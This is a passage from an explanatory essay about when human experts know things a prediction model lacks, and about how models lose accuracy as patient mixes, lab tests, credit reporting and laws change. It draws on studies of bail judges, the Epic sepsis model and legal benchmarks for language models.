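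The swaps suggest that the physicians add something to the score, though a hospital looking only at accuracy might conclude that they don't. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, there were 44 in which only one patient had an adverse outcome and the physicians admitted only one of the two. They admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome in 42 of those pairs, so swapping the decisions made them worse 42 times and better twice. If the physicians had been guessing, the probability of a result that lopsided would be less than one in ten billion. The reported p-value is "below 0.001" only because 1,000 shuffles cannot produce a much smaller one.

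Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as an example of what the physicians might have known about. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of taking them, but a physician can ask. However, the study doesn't show that physicians used this fact, because the test can detect that they used extra information but can't identify it.

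A more mundane explanation is that physicians see the actual blood test results and vital signs, while the score puts them into broad bands. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the unrounded values. They found 36 swaps for the worse and 6 for the better, so rounding probably doesn't fully explain the result. However, no two patients matched exactly on the unrounded values, so this version of the test is only approximately valid.

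A more serious problem is that the physician's decision might affect the outcome, which the test doesn't account for. An urgent procedure in hospital counts as an adverse outcome, but a patient with the same bleed who goes home and recovers, or who seeks help from a different hospital system, is counted as having had none. This alone could make admitted patients look more in need of admission than those sent home. A gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and the researchers could see when a discharged patient came back to the same hospital system. These two facts reduce the problem but probably don't remove it entirely.

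The result also applies only to these nine facts. A model with access to the whole medical record might have much of the information the physicians had. The test pools all the physicians, so it can't show whether most of them or only a few had useful extra information.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a method for using such information once a test has found it. The method finds groups of cases that no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart, then uses human judgement to predict outcomes within each group. The paper proves that this can outperform every model in the class. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies a method of this kind to the bleeding patients discussed earlier.

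### Extra knowledge that changes no decision

An expert's information is useful to an organisation only if it would change what the organisation does. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 30%, and a radiologist's opinion would raise it to 60%. If a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, doctors should treat above 50%, so the opinion changes the decision. If an unnecessary treatment is five times as bad as a missed disease, they should treat only above 83%, so the patient goes untreated with or without the opinion. If a missed disease is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, they should treat above 17%, so the patient is treated either way.

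Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define the value of an expert's information as the expected loss from sticking with the action the model alone would recommend. They measured it for five radiologists and an X-ray model, using 500 chest X-rays and five conditions (25 radiologist-condition pairs). On average, the radiologists' readings substantially improved the model's probabilities. When all errors were weighted equally, the readings that improved the probabilities most also tended to be the most valuable for decisions, with an average correlation of 0.48 across the 25 pairs.

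When unnecessary treatment was five times as bad, the link disappeared. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's reading never changed the best action. Even in the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the reading changed the best action only 2.6% of the time, so a hospital that sent those X-rays for human review would have wasted nearly all of that effort.

The experiment treated the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the improvement may reflect radiologists agreeing with one another rather than a better view of the disease. The argument about costs doesn't depend on this. That argument means a positive result from ExpertTest is a reason to look further, but an organisation still has to work out whether the extra information would change enough decisions to justify paying for it.

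### Outcomes that nobody sees

ExpertTest needs an outcome for every case. The hospitals had these outcomes because they could see whether discharged patients came back. Lenders and courts usually have outcomes only for the loans they granted and the defendants they released (selective labels).

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan with identical files. The underwriter accepts 80, and 4 of them default. If the underwriter refused the other 20 more or less arbitrarily, about 1 of them would have defaulted. If the underwriter refused them after hearing that their employer was closing, perhaps 10 would have. The lender's records are the same in both cases. The lender can tell from them only that between 4 and 24 of the 100 applicants would have defaulted if all had received loans.

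Missing outcomes are a particular problem for ExpertTest, because it gets information only from pairs of similar people whom the expert treated differently. For loans, the underwriter refused one person in each such pair, so that person's outcome is missing.

A developer who trains a model only on granted loans has the same problem. If underwriters rejected most applicants with some warning sign and accepted only those with a good explanation, the sign will look harmless in the data. If the model then accepts everyone with that sign, more borrowers will default than its test results predicted.

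### Bail decisions in New York

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, which partly solves this problem. Lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to observe how people behave when released, including some whom a strict judge would have jailed.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York City judges with a model. They trained the model on released defendants to predict who would fail to return to court, using the current charge, criminal record and age. They then took the defendants released by lenient judges, whose outcomes were all known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until the total matched that of stricter judges. The defendants who were left missed fewer court dates than those the stricter judges had released, so the model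 had chosen better. Because the model only added people to the jailed group, the researchers didn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done if released.

The best-known results come from a simulation that used the model to decide every case. It suggested that New York could cut crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. The researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar recorded inputs. This assumes the judges knew nothing important beyond those inputs, which is the point in dispute. If a judge jailed someone because of a threat made in the courtroom, the estimated risk is too low. The percentages are therefore less certain, and the comparison with lenient judges is better evidence that the model could improve on the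 judges.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan reached a more cautious figure in another study of New York judges. He estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Judges who override a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges who worked without it. Giving judges a risk score they can overrule is closer to how most courts work and to Meehl's broken-leg case.

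*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

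A judge might override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, even if they agree with it about who is risky. To separate this preference from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, they estimated how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court date or been arrested again. Any remaining difference in those rates had to come from the judge's choice of whom to release.

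They still needed outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released and the judge detained. They estimated these using the random assignment of cases to judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. Without this step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all badly.

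They used it to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half or close to all. The 90% estimate is firmer. It fell only to 87% when the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point.

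Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the city had released everyone, 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people whom judges released. Although the rate would have been lower, more people would have committed misconduct. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to about 147.

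The 10% of judges who did better appear to have had real skill, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half. Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues modeled the judges' decisions from the recorded inputs, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so the extra information they used was helping. The worse judges did less well than their model, so for them the extra information was mostly noise.

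A few findings may help explain the difference between better and worse judges. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience made no clear difference.

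These findings are consistent with the hospital study because ExpertTest tests for any useful extra information, while Angelova and colleagues measured whether that information outweighed the errors that came with it. A judge could pass the first test and fail the second, like the expert in the opening example who had seen $U$ but still performed worse than the model.

The judges also had much less chance than emergency physicians to learn facts outside the recorded inputs. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted under five minutes and rarely included questions from the judge. An emergency physician examines the patient and talks to them. The two groups probably don't gain equally from unrecorded facts, and a bail result from one city is weak evidence about doctors or loan officers who know their clients.

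Results from other professions are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't fit.

Even in bail, the evidence doesn't all favour the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial that randomly chose whether a judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge. Angelova and colleagues matched release rates but this trial did not, so some of that gap could come from the score being harsher or more lenient than the judge.

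Getting judges to follow recommendations more often doesn't seem to help much either. A follow-up by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Dyevre's review of the wider research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

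On these estimates, banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Letting only the best judges override would work better, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to identify the best ones reliably.

### Whether models that read notes or ask questions close the gap

The bleeding score uses nine facts because doctors needed something they could add up quickly. Language models don't have this restriction. They can read a doctor's notes, where the doctor may well have mentioned blood thinners, or ask the patient directly. Either would move facts from $U$ to $X$.

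Some recent tests suggest that AI systems can get the facts they need by asking for them. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either a Google language model or a primary care physician by text chat. The model had to question the patients itself, and its diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. However, physicians don't usually work by text chat, which also rules out a physical examination. The actors also had prepared answers, whereas real patients may not realise that something is worth mentioning.

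Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public short medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong. The language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. One reason was that people using the models often left important details out of their messages. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Models of late 2026 are far more capable and may ask better follow-up questions.

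In the bail trial, a language model also made less accurate decisions than the judge it replaced, but that model, too, is now old.

None of these experiments measured what the expert still knew after the model had read or asked everything it could. ExpertTest can measure this, because users can match cases on a model's prediction instead of its inputs. Alur and colleagues did this with the bleeding score and found 36 swaps for the worse and 3 for the better among 1,000 pairs with equal scores. A hospital could do the same with a language model that reads notes, by pairing patients to whom the model gave the same risk. If physicians could still tell which patient in a pair would need treatment, some of $U$ would remain.

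*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a related method. It uses people's unaided decisions as a proxy for what they know, and measures how much the best possible decision improves when those decisions are added to the AI's information. In its medical example, the researchers generated the "human" decisions by applying rules to written radiology reports. These decisions contained useful information that the AI's explanations lacked. In that case, at least, the missing information was already in text that a language model could read.

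But a radiology report exists because a radiologist looked at the image, and a note about blood thinners exists because a doctor thought to ask. A model that reads such notes still depends on the expert's judgement about what to look for and write down. If a hospital then cuts the time its doctors spend with patients because the model performs so well, the notes will contain less, and facts that had moved into $X$ will return to $U$.

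## When the cases or the measurements change

A system can become less accurate even when its rules and the standards of the professionals it imitates stay the same. It may start assessing different kinds of people, or a number in people's records may no longer mean what it did when developers built the system.

Even the weather can make a model less accurate. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use a model from Epic Systems to predict which patients will miss their appointments. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) matched 2.9 million of its predictions with weather records. During heat waves, floods and storms, the share of missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points. The model's AUC, which was only 0.65 on ordinary days, fell by as much as 0.08. Guessing scores 0.5, so at worst the model lost more than half of its small advantage over guessing.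 This was a relationship shift, because patients with the same records became more likely to miss appointments. The study found the shift afterwards in the logs, but a receptionist could have predicted it from the weather.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model to estimate the risk that a chronically ill patient will be hospitalised within a year. Nurses follow up more often with patients at higher risk. Clalit trained the model on data from 2018, using 48 inputs, including the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when tissue is damaged.

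In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit. About three months later, in mid-2023, its software for monitoring the model's inputs detected that the LDH values had changed, and an investigation traced the change to the kit. The laboratory staff had known about the kit from the first day, so a phone call could have made the investigation unnecessary.

The values changed slowly because the model uses each patient's last result. Someone tested in January 2023 kept a value from the old kit until their next blood test, so the distribution kept changing for 18 months. During that time the LDH column mixed results from two kits. Shifting the whole column by a constant would not have fixed it, because the right correction depended on the date of each test.

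Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, give changing laboratory protocols as an example of input shift. That fits a laboratory that starts testing different patients. A new kit can do something else. Suppose it reads 20 units higher than the old one on the same blood. A patient who now scores 250 would have scored 230 before, so

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y\mid X=250)=P_{\text{old}}(Y\mid X=230)$$

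A value of 250 now indicates a different risk, so this is also a relationship shift. Clalit's monitoring detected it because the values themselves also changed.

The evidence of harm is thin. Noori and colleagues reran the model on records from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the kit had moved the estimated risk by no more than 0.1 percentage points for just over 90% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. They argue that even small changes could lead to clinically meaningful errors, and say the effect could have been larger if the model had relied more on LDH. But the simulation didn't test whether the kit made the predictions match real hospital admissions less well, or whether any patient waited too long for a nurse.

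### Tests that doctors stop ordering

A change in how often doctors order a test can matter more than a change in the test itself. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They then simulated how it would have performed under changes that took place between 2010 and 2020.

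In 2015 two of the hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The researchers' method detected no shift, even though doctors have to interpret a detectable troponin level differently after such an upgrade. It did detect a shift when another hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran. Doctors use these tests when they suspect heart failure and blood clots, respectively. After the BNP change, the model's AUC was 0.26 lower for patients with diseases of the nervous system and 0.23 lower for those with neurodevelopmental disorders.

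One plausible explanation is that a test order reflects a doctor's suspicion. If doctors order a D-dimer test whenever they suspect a clot, a blank in that field means that nobody suspected one. If the hospital then tells its doctors to order fewer tests, a blank becomes much weaker evidence of that. Doctors on the ward would know about such an instruction, but the model receives only the blank. In this case, nobody seems to have noticed the shift at the time, and the researchers found it years later.

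BEACON, a model used in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure, shows how a missing test can mislead. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A clinician could easily read a falling score as a sign of recovery when only the age of the data had changed, though a nurse at the bedside could see whether the patient was actually getting better. BEACON's developers had checked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, but their check left out the periods when recent measurements were missing. The new analysis covered only 72 patients, and those who went a long time without a test may have looked healthier to staff.

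### The Epic sepsis model before and during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly but often struggle to recognise. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The model did badly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

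Much of that gap came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones, ignored any score that came after a clinician had intervened, and found that only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

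Hospitals' patients changed when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a typical day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after.

Part of that rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the rate from 9% to about 14%. The rest came from a 43% increase in alerts, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

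Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The nurses knew that a new virus was filling the wards, but the model, released in 2018, had no input for that information.

It is less clear what kind of shift this was. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call the alerts "spurious" in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. On their account, the pandemic caused a relationship shift between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from the virus. But Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched. More than a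 quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified very sick people, which would make this mainly an input shift.

Pausing the alerts could be sensible in either case. Hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and it might not have suited patients with a viral infection.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found no such surge in alerts during the pandemic. The researchers trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then ran them on later records up to 2021. AUC did not change significantly from year to year. The sepsis and delirium models became less well calibrated (their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed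 rates), but the researchers estimated that this made no difference to the models' clinical usefulness. Most of the researchers work for Dedalus, a healthcare software company. The models were tested on stored records, so no nurse had to respond to the alerts.

### The second version of the sepsis model

The first version of the Epic sepsis model continued to perform poorly in some places. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Its AUC in published tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

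Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built on a different kind of model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version outperformed the first at all four health systems, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

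| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC of version 2 | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

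The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later, in patients already in hospital for something else, tends to be more complicated and harder to predict. The model's accuracy might therefore fall at a hospital that started to take more complex cases, even if its software and standards of care stayed the same. The thresholds also differ a lot, so if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases.

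Most alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes running version 2 for over five months in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three established definitions, a spread nearly as wide as that between the four health systems in the table. When the researchers used the definition on which they had trained the model and counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent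 skill may therefore come from signs that a doctor was already worried, as with the first version.

A model's measured performance also depends on how it is scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 of the model when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately.

Dutta and colleagues also checked the model's accuracy week by week and found no decline during the study, which is reassuring about ordinary conditions. But their study and the four-system study both used data from 2023 or later, so neither shows how version 2 would perform in a disruption like that of March 2020. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2 to predict sepsis, and more than 100 were still using version 1.

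### Missed payments that never reached the credit file

A government can change what a record means for millions of people at once. US lenders rely on credit scores, which summarise how a person has borrowed and repaid, usually on a scale from 300 to 850. A missed student-loan payment normally lowers the score. In March 2020 the federal government paused payments on the student loans it held, and credit files showed the paused loans as up to date.

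Before the pause, a clean student-loan record was evidence that the borrower could keep up with the bills. During the pause it was evidence of very little, because nobody had to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of student-loan borrowers would normally miss payments, and that these people default on a new car loan 30% of the time, compared with 5% for everyone else. A lender who can tell the groups apart expects 5% of those with clean files to default. Once the missed payments vanish, everyone's file is clean, and the true rate among clean files is

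$$0.10\times0.30+0.90\times0.05=0.075$$

or 7.5%. The lender's formula still gives 5%.

The pause also left borrowers with more cash each month, which probably made their other loans safer for a while. The more dangerous period began when payments restarted in October 2023, because the government kept missed payments off credit files for another year. Federal student loans generally appear as delinquent only after 90 days, so credit files didn't start to show the missed payments until early 2025, more than a year after people began falling behind.

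When reporting resumed, credit scores fell sharply. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that nearly 8% of student debt was at least 90 days late in the first quarter of 2025, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. More than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points from their scores, and more than a million lost at least 150 points.

Most of these people had not become riskier that winter. The pause had caused a relationship shift, since a clean file no longer meant what it used to, and the return of reporting caused an abrupt input shift as the marks reappeared. The policy was public from the first day, so nobody needed a statistical alarm to notice. The New York Fed's economists warned in March 2025 that more than nine million borrowers could see their scores drop substantially. The missing fact was whether a particular applicant was keeping up with the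 payments, and a loan officer could have found out by asking to see a recent statement.

The New York Fed's figures measure how far the scores moved, but not how many loans went bad because lenders had trusted the earlier scores. Some lenders may have allowed for the pause in their own models.

### How often accuracy falls

Changes in the inputs are so common that finding one is only weak evidence of a change in accuracy. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared 48 measurements across three collections of intensive-care records. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in their mean, variance, minimum and maximum. However, the collections cover so many patients that even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

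A better test is whether an old model does worse than a new one on current patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) made this comparison in 1,010 tests, covering 242 health outcomes between 2015 and 2020. The older model did worse across the whole population in 9.7% of the tests, and for at least one group of patients in 93%. An algorithm that searches for a badly affected group will often find one, so the 93% doesn't mean that most patients got worse predictions. But the losses within these groups were much larger than those across the population. Acute bronchitis, sinusitis and cough were among the outcomes flagged in 2020, perhaps because the pandemic changed who went to a doctor with a cough.

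A single organisation's overall figures can also hide serious errors in small groups. Mount Sinai's model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. The mix of patients was very different in the evening, when women's health made up 42% of appointments, compared with 6% at other times. Evening appointments accounted for only 0.07% of all predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures.

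Gradual changes can also accumulate and make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested an intensive-care sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

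Moving a system to a new place seems riskier than leaving it where it is for a few years. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. The models that stayed in the two German hospitals and at Mass General Brigham held steady, but these were different models doing different jobs, so the comparison is rough. The direction of the move may also matter. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at teaching hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detected shift, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to teaching hospitals.

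## When the law or the professional standard changes

In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to the old-age lump sum that the Social Security Fund owed her sister, who had died without a spouse, children or parents. The statute listed the relatives who could inherit the money, and siblings were not on the list. An amendment in 2015 added siblings, so the same claim would now succeed.

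A legislature causes a relationship shift when it changes the law. Unlike the shift caused by a heat wave or a new virus, this one is deliberate and has a published effective date. Courts cause the same kind of shift when they overrule a precedent, as do medical societies when they revise a guideline. An expert label that was right when it was written is then wrong for new cases.

### Old labels in the training data

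*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tenancy law. Before 1 January 2025, a tenant's objection to a landlord's notice had to be in writing and signed. Since then, an email has been enough.

Suppose a tenants' association has files on 900 tenants who objected by email before 2025, and its lawyers labelled every objection invalid. Each year it adds 100 new cases, which the lawyers label valid. If the association retrains its model on all the files after one year, the model learns

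$$P(\text{valid}\mid\text{email})=\frac{100}{900+100}=10\%$$

The right answer for a new case is 100%. Valid labels would not outnumber invalid ones until the tenth year, so waiting for new data to correct the model is a poor plan. The association could add the date of the objection to the model's inputs, or ask its lawyers to relabel the 900 old cases as if they had happened today.

Relabelling works only if the old files contain the facts that the new rule depends on. They may not, because an amendment can make decisive a fact that nobody used to record. For example, a Thai lawyer handling a death claim before 2015 had little reason to write down whether the dead person had siblings.

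### How much of the law changes

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how quickly legal answers go out of date. It compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions, as it stood on the day of each decision, with the law on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the data go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

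Those figures overstate how many cases would now come out differently, because a decision counts as affected if even one of its citations has changed, and many amendments alter only the wording. The change is much smaller over a short period. The same group had published a set of 3,729 questions on Thai civil and commercial law based on the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the set's citations were out of date.

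Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how an outdated or anachronistic version of the law affects an answer by giving 13 open-weight language models 1,670 questions drawn from court decisions. Each model received the provisions the court had relied on, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stand now. A panel of three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use.

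| What has happened to the cited law since the decision | Questions | Average points lost by reading today's text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, but only in wording | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, and the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The models' verdicts worsened less than their reasoning. On questions about repealed law, they agreed with the court 58.4% of the time when given the old text and 53.9% when given today's. For amended law, the figures were 59.2% and 57.6%. The experiment also left out the strongest models. In a separate ranking where models could search the law in force at the time, the best model scored 7.78 and the best open-weight model 6.39. A stronger model might therefore be better at noticing that a text is too recent for the case.

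The length of an amendment is a poor guide to its effect. One amendment to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with one to Section 115, which removed a protection for people who had bought property from a bankrupt in good faith. Another amendment rewrote the rule on dividing property after a divorce to refer to each spouse instead of the man and the woman, but the property is still split equally. A program that only measures how much text has changed could easily rank the divorce amendment as the more significant of the two.

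Developers who use standard legal tests are unlikely to notice any of this. A model can cite the correct section number but rely on the wrong version of the text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, and none grades a model on whether it used the right version of the law.

### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

War changed Ukrainian law and the cases before Ukrainian courts at the same time. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, divided court decisions into a pre-war period (2008–2013), the years after Russia annexed Crimea (2014–2021) and the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). For each period, Ovcharov trained a simple classifier on 5,000 decisions to predict a case's outcome from the words and word pairs in the text. Ovcharov then tested each classifier on 1,000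 decisions from every period.

The pre-war classifier correctly classified 86.5% of pre-war cases but 58.6% of cases from the full-scale war, a drop of 27.9 percentage points. Ovcharov notes that the drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of seven language models on a similar task. That gap is 9.2 points when calculated from the paper's scores, although its text gives 12.1.

Most of the 27.9-point drop, however, occurred because cases from the full-scale war were harder to predict. Even a classifier trained on those cases was right about only 69.3% of them, which puts this part of the drop at 17.2 points. The other 10.7 points came from training on pre-war decisions. Two language models that Ovcharov had not trained on any of the periods also did much worse on the recent cases, with accuracy falling from 90.5% to 61.3% and from 88.1% to 66.1%.

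Even the 10.7 points may be only partly due to changes in the law. Parliament created new crimes, such as collaborating with the enemy, and martial law altered court procedure. But courts also heard many more prosecutions for desertion and draft evasion, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this input shift from that of the legal changes.

The classifier trained on wartime cases did fairly well on pre-war ones, at 79.5%. Ovcharov attributes this to courts still applying most of the old statutes alongside the new ones, so that recent decisions contain both. This result favours training on the latest period if an organisation can use only one.

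### Overruled precedents

When a court overrules a precedent, the old opinion stays in the law reports unchanged. A reader learns only from a later opinion that the old one no longer binds anyone. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether language models could find this information. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion (typically about 17,600 words), and asked which earlier case or cases it had overruled.

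Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%, while the other three managed 33% or less. Accuracy depended on when the court had done the overruling:

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 54% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 72% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by modern legal writing. The decline is steep for GPT-5 but mild for Gemini, and GPT-5's 35% in the earliest period is only 6 out of 17 pairs. Both models are more than a year old.

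The test was easier than legal research in one respect, because the models were given the overruling opinion. Someone asking a model about an old precedent usually doesn't know that a later opinion exists, so they can't supply it. The test also used only cases in which a majority of the Court said outright that it was overruling a precedent. Judges often narrow a precedent or decline to extend it without saying so, and a lawyer then has to decide whether a rule encoded from it still holds.

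### When the newest text is the wrong one

Courts generally judge past events by the law in force at the time, so that people can know the rules when they act. Having the system look up the current law before it answers therefore works for a question about something that happened today, but may supply the wrong law for an earlier event.

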